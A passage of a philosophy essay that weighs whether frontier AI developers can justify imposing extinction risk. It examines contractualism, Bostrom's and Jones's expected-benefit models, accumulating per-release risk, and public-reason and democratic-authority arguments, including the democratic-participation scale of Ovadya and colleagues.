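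Curran thinks this is less strange than it looks. On this view, an average death toll matters only as a guide to what will probably happen, and so to how one person can defend a choice to another. Someone can object to the independent risk by pointing to deaths that will happen, but can object to the correlated risk only by pointing to a remote possibility. That explains the difference, but many people will still think a theory is wrong if it treats possible extinction more leniently than 8,000 deaths.

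The picture changes when the risk to each person rises to 10%, roughly the estimate that Evan Hubinger gave for the next decade.

| Risk of death to each person | What would happen | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million, independent | About 8,000 deaths | 21 minutes | 40 years |
| One in a million, fully correlated | Everyone dies or nobody does | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
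| 10%, independent | About 800 million deaths | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10%, fully correlated | Everyone dies or nobody does | 4 years | 4 years |

Nobody could justify a four-year loss by offering other people an extra month, so both versions forbid the technology at 10%. They also agree on the size of the complaint when the risk is fully correlated, meaning that either everybody dies or nobody does, because the chance that somebody dies is then the same as each person's own chance. The dispute between Frick and Holm therefore matters a good deal for scattered harms, such as deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals, but makes little difference to how strongly people can object to extinction.

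A defender of the ex post version might try to avoid discounting a 10% risk by calling the harm foreseeable. Endörfer says that a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a chance of roughly 1/*n*, or, put another way, if it is nearly certain that at least one of them will suffer it. These two conditions are not quite the same. With independent risks of exactly 1/*n*, the chance that somebody suffers is only about 63% in a large population. The conditions differ far more when the risks are correlated. If *n* is the world's population, a 10% risk of extinction exposes each person to about 800 million times 1/*n*, but there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer seems to have near-certainty in mind, and a 10% chance of extinction falls well short of it.

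*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) argues for discounting complaints by the objective chance of harm, meaning how likely the harm really is, rather than how likely it seems to people who lack information. A trained model may already have dangerous goals or already be safe. If so, a 10% risk estimate partly reflects the developers' ignorance, which they could not use to discount anyone's complaint. They also could not apply Steuwer's test until they understood their own model.

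### When the danger is small, and when stopping changes little

Curran's main example is about AI, though it concerns a donor rather than a developer. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, all of whom face a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the same AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, which would save 50 lives on average, 40 more than the treatment.

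Contractualists have to tell Arthur to treat the ten patients rather than support the research, because each patient faces near-certain death, while the research would lower each citizen's risk by only one in two million. If the citizens' risks were independent, the ex post version would favour the research, because about 100 citizens would die without it and about 50 with it, and the 50 people saved would outnumber the ten patients. But in a catastrophe the citizens' risks are not independent. Curran suggests that no theory may be able both to protect the man on the track and to let people attend to catastrophic risks.

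None of this excuses a frontier developer. Arthur only fails to remove a danger, whereas a developer creates one that may be 100,000 times greater. But Curran also argues, in reply to critics, that the strength of a complaint depends mainly on how much a choice changes the risk, however large the risk was to begin with, and this could help a developer. Suppose that one company's withdrawal would lower the chance of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%, because its rivals would carry on. A person with 40 years left would then lose about two weeks of expected life from that company's decision to continue.

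Contractualists answer that the test compares principles for everybody rather than single decisions. Permitting all developers to build dangerous systems and forbidding all of them differ by the full ten percentage points. This is a good answer to the industry as a whole, but it is less helpful to a single company that is willing to stop and can't make the others do the same.

### A patient, a child and a farmer

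So far everyone in the example has had the same amount to lose. In reality, a dying patient might welcome a gamble that would be terrible for a child.

Suppose the patient has one year to live and a cure would give them 30 more. A healthy ten-year-old has 70 years ahead, and a 20-year-old farmer in Malawi has 50. A 10% risk of extinction reduces the patient's expected life by about five weeks, the child's by seven years and the farmer's by five. Suppose also that if all goes well, better medicine will add ten years to the child's life but only two to the farmer's, because it arrives late and costs too much. After allowing for the 10% chance that nobody lives to receive it, the child gains a net two years of expected life and the farmer loses about three.

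The farmer then has the strongest complaint against permission. But the patient has a stronger complaint against prohibition if frontier AI offers more than about an 11% chance of a cure in time. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the conclusion. The argument depends on how much sooner frontier models would bring a cure, and for whom, but developers rarely give figures for either.

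The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how superintelligence might affect life expectancy, but an average gain would not justify the risk to the farmer. Sven Ove Hansson's fair exchange would protect the farmer completely, since it requires every person to benefit on balance. Scanlon's test offers less protection, because the farmer may have to accept a loss if somebody else would otherwise lose much more.

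Because the test ignores how many people have a complaint, one patient with a strong enough complaint could defeat a ban even if most of humanity would be worse off without it. Frick faces a similar problem in a case about a trapped miner called Jones. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Under the ex ante version, Jones should be rescued, because his complaint is against certain death. The same is true with 1,000 other miners and 20 lives at stake, and Frick concedes that this goes too far. He therefore allows reasons from outside contractualism, such as a much greater loss of life, to override it sometimes. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and a theory that must be overridden by outside reasons whenever it gives the wrong answer doesn't explain much by itself.

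Kumar, who, like Frick, favours the ex ante version, denies that contractualism has this problem. He argues that when the choice between curing the sick and vaccinating people at risk affects how many are expected to live, contractualist reasoning itself requires vaccination. If he is right, the patient could not insist on a cure when vaccination was expected to save more lives.

Here the ex post version requires less caution, though it usually requires more. Disease kills tens of millions of people a year, and powerful AI would very probably save at least one of them if it didn't kill everyone. That person's complaint against a ban is a complaint against death and is hardly discounted at all, while the complaint against extinction is discounted by 90%. So the ex post version, taken strictly, would favour building the technology for the sake of a single patient.

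Some contractualists would avoid this result by letting complaints add up when they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. Curran judges whether they are serious enough by what people must sacrifice for strangers. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road where there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him. He has to cross, so tiny risks of death don't count against a near-certain death. But hardly anyone would say that he must accept a 10% chance of dying. By this standard, eight billion people could combine their complaints against the patient's if each faced a 10% risk, but not if each faced a one-in-a-million risk. This seems much closer to what most people would think about extinction. Contractualists who accept it also concede much of Fried's point that nobody can regulate risk without letting numbers count.

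The patient's complaint is also weaker if there is a third option. Specialised medical AI might find the same cure without anyone building superintelligence, or a slower programme might find it a little later. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. The patient could then complain only about how much lower their chance of a cure would be under the safer option. A developer who appeals to dying patients should therefore have to show that those patients need a frontier model in particular.

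### Paying the people who lose

Compensation can also change the result of the test, because it reduces what the worst-placed person loses. Endörfer argues that only the ex post version properly explains why victims should receive compensation.

Endörfer's example, taken from Kumar, is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths as Jeb does, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The airlines could promise $500,000 to anyone hit, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the injury, or they could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so the ex ante version gives Jeb no reason to reject the advance payment. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, he would have a reason to prefer it. Endörfer thinks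 it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid.

Kumar thinks airlines may fly if they take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. A defender of the ex ante version could also say that everyone has a general duty to help an injured person. Endörfer replies that if this help is worth as much as the $500,000, the ex post version would permit flying too, and the ex ante version would lose its main advantage of forbidding less. If the help stops at a trip to hospital, Endörfer argues, the result is still callous.

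He therefore builds the payment into the ex post version. Once Jeb has been fully compensated, the passengers who would have to give up flying if it were banned have the strongest remaining complaint, so air travel is permissible. The ex post version then forbids much less than its critics suppose. There are limits, because the people who pay can complain if the cost is ruinous. Payment also does not excuse every kind of treatment. For example, it is wrong to fire a revolver with five loaded chambers at a stranger's legs, even if the shooter pays compensation afterwards.

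For frontier AI, Endörfer's argument matters most to people who lose their jobs. Free access to a chatbot, or a small dividend for everybody, is like the 50 cents. It may be worth something to the average worker but does little for an illustrator or a call-centre employee whose occupation has disappeared. A principle that permitted automation would be much harder for these workers to reject if it guaranteed them a comparable income.

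Death is different because no payment makes up for it. Endörfer would still permit a deadly practice that prevents more deaths than it causes, such as letting ambulances break traffic rules in emergencies. A developer whose models might help someone release a pathogen could try to make this case with evidence about lives saved. When a practice is nearly certain to cause deaths and provides only convenience, Endörfer accepts prohibiting it, even if that means moving flight paths away from houses.

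### Whether extinction adds a complaint of its own

If different people's complaints can't be added together, a 10% risk to everyone alive is no harder to justify than a 10% risk to one hermit with the same number of years left. Most people would think it far harder, and some of their reasons are personal ones that a contractualist can recognise. A woman of 85 may lose only a few years of her own life, but extinction would also kill her grandchildren and everyone who might have read the book she is writing. Dying along with everyone she loves is a heavier burden than dying while they live on. The dying patient may feel the same, and might refuse a cure with a 10% chance of killing their children, which weakens the patient's complaint against a ban.

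Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. It is doubtful that they could complain, because they would never exist. Curran sets that puzzle aside and assumes that future people have full claims, but argues that these claims are usually very weak because people today can seldom do much to change the prospects of anyone in the distant future. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do.

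The argument from weak influence doesn't fit a company that thinks its work has a 10% chance of ending humanity, since extinction would greatly affect the distant future. But the puzzle Curran sets aside is then hard to avoid. The people with the most to lose would never live, and it isn't clear that anyone can owe them a justification.

A contractualist can still say that ending humanity would be terrible apart from what it does to each person. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another, which leaves room for other kinds of wrong, and ending science, music and every human language could be one of them. A developer who had answered every living person's complaint would still have to explain why it was worth risking that.

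## The view that large enough expected benefits justify the risk

The most direct justification a developer could give is that people may impose a risk on others if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, even if some of those at risk would refuse. Economists often reason this way about roads and vaccines, and a few writers have applied the same reasoning to superintelligence.

### The people who die while others wait

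About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illness and old age. If superintelligence could cure what kills them, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths. These deaths are central to the case for going ahead in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

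Contractualism would compare such a patient's complaint with other people's one at a time. The expected-benefit view adds everyone's gains and losses together. In its simplest form, it tells a developer to proceed if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *G* is the total gain if all goes well, and *L* is the total loss if it does not. *G* and *L* are both measured against what would happen if nobody went ahead, and in the same unit, which can be years of life, money or well-being. The two sides are equal when *p* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is the highest risk the rule allows.

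### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom measures outcomes in years of life and counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also supposes that if superintelligence arrives safely, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

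The gain is therefore 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the highest tolerable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 20/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

These limits depend heavily on the assumed gain. The 20-year-old farmer in Malawi from the earlier example had 50 years left and stood to gain two, so the limit is about 4%. Bostrom offers no evidence that superintelligence would deliver 1,400 years. He argues that the figure is conservative because it ignores progress against accidents and infections, but it is still an assumption about a technology nobody has built.

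The 97% limit also comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. In practice, developers could wait while researchers make the technology safer, so Bostrom also works out how long a delay would be worthwhile. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the initial risk of extinction and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

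*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a launch anyway, so the net loss is also about two points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the optimal delay in the model is eight months.

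| Initial risk of extinction | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% falls between the first two rows. At that estimate, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, and to wait about 19 months if it removes half. Slow progress can favour an early launch because people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but by this reasoning that would be a reason to wait only if waiting made a plan more likely.

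Bostrom then revises the model to favor more caution. He concedes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die at once or double their remaining years, although under the simple rule taking that bet is as good as refusing it. He therefore gives less weight to additional years in a long life and to years in the distant future, while assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under this version is after 8.4 years, when the chance of extinction is still 21%.

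He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly towards AI that could be launched and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. In one scenario, such AI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If developers could instead build it immediately, the best choice under the model would be to do so and then wait 1.3 years before launching.

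Bostrom thinks a longer wait, of 50 years, might make sense if people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, since most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. He also warns that a badly run pause could push research into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

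### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) first supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. On these assumptions, it is worth starting to use AI because the 10% gain is larger.

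As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as before, so they will pay more to avoid a risk. In this model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half when gamma is 1, a quarter when it is 2, and an eighth when it is 3.

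With gamma at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% chance of extinction, and with gamma at 3 they should accept a 2% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and they should not use the AI at all.

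Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking to get the technology.

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however much a person consumes, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Longer life can justify more, because it adds years rather than making each year richer, and extinction also takes away years.

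At a gamma of 2 or 3, Hubinger's 10% risk is too high if AI only makes people rich, but acceptable if it also doubles their life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A developer who relies on this argument therefore needs evidence about medicine much more than forecasts of economic growth. Jones presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter, and does not claim that they settle whether to stop AI.

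The results can also depend on details of the computation. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety work. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Aaronson's 2% and Decker's reshuffled deaths

Other defenders of going ahead rely less on formal models. Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2%, which he called his "Faust parameter", in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Under Bostrom's simple rule, about ten extra months of life would be enough to justify a 2% risk, so Aaronson's limit is strict by comparison.

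Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He later joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had got his extinction estimate by averaging his most worried friends' 50% with his other friends' 0.1%. He added that it covered only the classic scenario of an AI pursuing some alien goal, and that he thought a catastrophe involving AI in some way was much more likely.

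In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway, and that advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent them. In his view, death harms nobody once it has happened, since the dead experience nothing. He adds that people endanger one another whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. He says that anyone who accepts those risks and then argues about how large a risk may be has already accepted that consequences determine whether a risk is justified.

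The argument about rearranged deaths fails because it would also apply to murder, which only brings forward a death that was going to happen. The years a murder takes from the victim are a large part of what makes it wrong. Bostrom's calculation also counts longer lives as a benefit, which they would not be if it didn't matter when people died.

Decker's point about everyday risks is better, but it does not show that only consequences matter. Klaus Steigleder's theory of rights takes the size of a risk into account without adding up gains and losses across the population.

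Decker also believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects the average person to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Neither cites a survey to support these claims.

### When every release gets its own 2%

As Häggström warned, even a low risk tolerance permits a large total risk if developers apply it separately to each model. At 2% per release, the total risk grows as follows.

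| Number of releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 38% |
| 36 | 52% |
| 48 | 62% |
| 60 | 70% |

The total risk passes Jones's 4.9% limit at the third release and his 29% limit at the seventeenth. For the total over 36 releases to stay within 2%, the risk from each release could be at most about one in 1,800.

A defender might reply that surviving a dozen releases is evidence that the risk was never 2%. That is reasonable if the models stay much the same, but less so if each one is more capable than the last. A defender could also say that benefits accumulate along with the risks, but Bostrom's result depends on cures that come from superintelligence, and the earlier models add risk without bringing most of that benefit. A developer using the expected-benefit rule should therefore apply it to the whole path to superintelligence.

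### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom's decision to count only living people is surprising, because he helped make the case for giving great weight to future generations. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If extinction would prevent all those lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of ten billion lives. By the same calculation, a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by as little as six in a billion.

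A much smaller concern for future generations also delays the best launch date. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The people making this sacrifice would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

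Another reader objected that Bostrom's approach implies that every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. He added that governments also spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. They do, but spending less on future people does not mean being indifferent to whether any exist.

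Defenders can also question whether people who never exist lose anything. Decker argues that nobody could offer them the deal, since even a slight change in the timing of a conception would produce a different person. But someone who finds that persuasive may still want humanity to continue, and the argument doesn't apply to that wish because a living person holds it.

Counting future people can favour either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's model, placing more weight on the future lowers the tolerable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer. This result comes from comparing AI now with no AI. If people could get the same medicine after a safer delay, most future generations would still benefit, and the argument for accepting such a risk now would be much weaker.

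### Who gains and who does the sum

The rule takes no account of how gains and losses are spread among people. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter pointed out that the rule would then permit the immediate deaths of 97 people out of 100 if the other three lived for 1,400 years each. The three would have 4,200 years between them, more than the 4,000 that all hundred would have had with 40 years left each.

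Bostrom answered that a 97% risk is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that calling it acceptable would be misleading. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are the same. Many people would agree, but that distinction isn't part of the rule and has to be justified separately. It also gives developers limited help, because they are building the technology, not just letting it advance.

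The average can also hide an unequal distribution of the gains. If superintelligence extended the lives of 3,000 billionaires to 1,400 years and did nothing for anyone else, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch, but this depends on the treatments reaching them.

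The people who estimate these quantities may also have more to gain than everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that those who take part in a successful launch might win unusual profits and glory, but he leaves this out of his analysis. Including these rewards would raise the risk they would tolerate. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, making the highest tolerable risk 33%, a founder who valued the resulting wealth and fame as much as another 20 years of life would tolerate 50%.

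Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does. This suspicion is a guess, but a developer supplies its own estimates of both the danger and the benefits, and a modest bias in either could change the result.

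### Speed limits, medicines and bans

Defenders can reply that governments trade some people's lives for other people's gains all the time. A higher speed limit saves millions of drivers a few minutes each but causes more deaths. Officials put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which junctions to rebuild, and Jones bases his estimates on a similar value, about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. If it is always wrong to weigh lives this way, much ordinary policy is wrong too.

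This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all such trades, but it gives less support to a gamble with everyone's life, because a government can lower a speed limit again if too many people die. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people think extinction calls for more caution.

The defenders' best reply is that a ban on superintelligence would also impose a risk on people who did not choose it. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease might lose her only chance of a cure because other people decided to wait without asking her. Someone who objects to AI development because eight billion people never consented to it has to explain why a ban doesn't need their consent too.

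One possible explanation is that a ban leaves the woman with an illness that nobody gave her, while a developer creates a new danger. This difference matters in medicine. Patients die while regulators wait for the results of drug trials, but a manufacturer is still not allowed to give an untested drug to people who have not agreed to take it. Those patients' deaths still matter, and a regulator who delayed a good drug for no reason would be seriously at fault.

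Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, since a heart patient decides whether to have the operation and risks only their own life. Häggström complains that the paper does not mention consent, and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. When a LessWrong reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. He is right, but that means even a correct calculation would not give a developer the right to decide for everyone else.

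## The view that only public reasons and democratic authority justify it

On resigning from Anthropic, Coxon called the race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (reported in Hajdari, *'A gamble with our lives'*). Someone could agree with this and still think the gamble is a good one, because the remark is about who decides to take it.

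Political philosophers have long faced a similar problem with governments, which tax and imprison people who never agreed to be governed. Many answer that such power is acceptable if its holders can defend it with reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept, and if they gained it through a procedure that treats everyone as an equal.

### What makes a reason public

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of this view in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought people in a free society will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good. In his view, a state that governs by one such outlook wrongs citizens who reasonably hold another. His principle of legitimacy therefore allows officials to use political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

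Public reason is the way of arguing that fits this principle. When basic rights or justice are at stake, citizens owe one another reasons based on values they share, such as safety and equal opportunity, and on evidence that doesn't depend on a particular creed. A government minister who wants to close factories on Sundays can say that workers need a day of rest. The minister may also believe that God commanded it, but can't give that as the only reason.

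Rawls's test applies to reasonable people, those willing to live on fair terms with others who disagree with them, so someone who refuses every arrangement has no veto. The test also differs from Scanlon's, which compares how much each person stands to lose. A public-reason theorist may set aside even an enormous benefit if it counts as a benefit only within one philosophy.

Rawls's successors disagree about whether everyone must accept the same reason for a law. Suppose a country requires a licence to train frontier models. A doctor supports the law because she fears engineered pathogens, a call-centre worker because he wants to keep his job, and a monk because he thinks machines should not imitate the soul. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), defended the convergence view, that a law can be justified if each person has a sufficient reason of their own. Jonathan Quong, in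 *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), defended the consensus view, that the reasons must be shared. Quong would set the monk's reason aside and ask whether the doctor's is good enough, since the monk can also see why a pathogen matters.

Convergence lets more reasons count both for and against a law. If an investor, judging by their own reasonable standards, ranks every licensing law below having none, Gaus's approach gives them something close to a veto. Gaus also presumed in favour of liberty, so anyone who wants to impose a rule has to justify it.

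That presumption is less useful to developers than it looks, because exposing strangers to a chance of death also interferes with them. On a natural extension of Gaus's view, the developer therefore needs a justification too. Any reasonable person with a good enough objection could then defeat that justification, which brings back much of the difficulty with requiring consent. Quong's version avoids this by allowing people to disagree about how much weight the shared reasons have.

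### Whether a company owes anyone public reasons

Rawls placed the duty of public reason on judges, officials, candidates and voters. He left churches, universities and other private associations free to act for their own reasons. On this reading, as long as Anthropic obeys the law, it doesn't owe the public a justification for training a model, just as a bakery doesn't owe one for selling bread.

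The case for extending the duty starts from Rawls. He focused on the main political and economic institutions, which he called the basic structure, because they shape people's prospects from birth and people can't easily leave them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI systems increasingly shape this structure and that some of them must therefore meet a standard of public justification. A company whose product could end most paid work, or give its owner more power than a government, is helping to set the terms on which everyone else lives.

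Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Democratic AI is Possible* without relying on Rawls. They think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision burdens or benefits third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. As developers themselves describe it, frontier development meets all three conditions.

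The duty to give public reasons is easier to defend if it covers only decisions that could change the basic terms of social life beyond repair, such as training a system that its makers expect to be superintelligent. A broader duty, covering all software or every update to a chatbot, is open to the objection that the car and the contraceptive pill also transformed society, and nobody asked their inventors for public reasons. That objection is much weaker against the narrower duty. Governments had decades to watch cars spread and to add driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. Carl Benz was not trying to build something better than people at nearly every task, and he didn't think his engine might kill everyone.

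Another option is to leave the duty with the government, which would have to give public reasons for letting companies proceed. The company would then need only the government's permission. This is simpler and closer to Rawls's view, but it depends on the government making a decision.

### Sorting the developers' reasons

Curing disease is the easiest of the developers' reasons to accept as public, because people need their health for almost any plan of life, whatever their religion or philosophy. But the claim that the cures need a frontier model must be public too, which means people outside the company must be able to check the evidence for it.

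National security also appeals to a shared value, since protecting people from attack is one of a state's basic purposes. But much of the evidence is secret, so citizens often can't judge whether a particular model makes them safer. And while an American may value an American lead in AI, a citizen of China or Malawi has little reason to accept a risk of death to preserve it.

Ending ageing is partly a public reason. Preventing dementia and frailty is ordinary medicine, but Bostrom's case also depends on centuries of extra life being worth having. Some religious believers expect something better after death, and some nonreligious people think a life needs an end to have a shape. They could decline a longer life if it were offered, but not the gamble taken to obtain it. Using those extra centuries to justify the gamble would therefore impose on them a view of a good life that they reject.

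Appeals to a cosmic future fail the test more clearly. The spread of digital "posthumans" that Torres described is a reason to endanger living people only for someone who already believes creating vast numbers of new minds would be worth it. Aaronson's hope for answers to humanity's greatest questions has a similar problem. Governments use taxes to pay for telescopes, but they don't ask taxpayers to risk their lives for astronomy.

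Opponents of AI have to meet the same standard. They can justify a ban to people who don't believe in God by appealing to living people's right not to be killed, but not by claiming that building minds is playing God.

A reason can also pass the test but be too weak to justify the risk. A developer who spoke only of curing cancer, and not of space, would still have to show that the chance of a cure outweighs a 10% risk of extinction, and people who care about both will disagree about whether it does. Reasons alone won't settle that disagreement, so someone must have the authority to settle it.

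Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but this doesn't give them democratic authority. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) discusses whether an AI could legitimately govern people, and cites the philosopher David Estlund on the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that whoever knows best has a right to rule. The fallacy applies equally to companies. Rost also contrasts Rawls, who tests the content of a justification, with Jürgen Habermas, who asks whether a law came from real deliberation among free and equal citizens. A developer who wrote an excellent public defence without such deliberation would satisfy at most Rawls's test.

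### Public input and public control

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) take the demand for authority further than most. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. Most debate about AI concerns rules that make development safer, but Lazar and Pascal think democracies should also ask whether they want AGI at all. At present, a few people at a few companies are making that choice. A board of directors can't represent everyone whose life AGI will change, even if its charter commits it to serving the public.

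They respond to the claim that AGI is inevitable by pointing out that societies have held back human cloning. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because human cloning never had anything like AI's potential for profit or military advantage.

Lazar and Pascal argue that even if citizens decided they wanted AGI, collecting the public's views along the way would not be enough, because developers would still set the agenda and decide where those views were welcome. In some choices, such as which data to train on, the public interest will conflict with investors' returns, and Lazar and Pascal expect developers to favour the investors because tens of billions of dollars are at stake. They cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when a nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. They favour close democratic oversight and a large publicly funded counterpart to the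 private laboratories.

They also worry that if AGI governs better than people do, officials will hand it more and more of the work, until it sets priorities as well as carrying them out. People could keep the formal power to overrule it but gradually stop using that power. A developer that solved every technical safety problem would still have to answer this worry, so it is hard for a company to claim that good engineering is all it owes.

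Developers' own experiments in consultation fall well short of this. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to devise democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave, but said the results would not be binding, at least for now. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Its staff removed duplicates, reworded the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it released.

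Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging such efforts, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their running example is a company writing rules on how far its AI may go in persuading people.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | A public process gives advice on a question the company has chosen. |
| 2 | The public process writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
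| 3 | The public process writes rules that the company can't veto. |
| 4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions, such as when a company is about to deploy a new model. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes run. |

Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiment as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. They don't rate OpenAI's programme, but its results bind nobody, so it can't be higher than level 1. Companies can go further. The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which puts those decisions at level 4, though its members are not representative of the public.

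The scale measures how much power a company has given up over a particular subject, and the company usually picks the subject. Giving participants Level 5 control over persuasion would still leave the company to decide whether to train a more dangerous model. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the safety thresholds a model must meet before release may be a suitable subject for democratic decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked its participants about anything like that, let alone whether the company should be pursuing superintelligence. To satisfy Lazar and Pascal, the participants would need the power to make the company stop.

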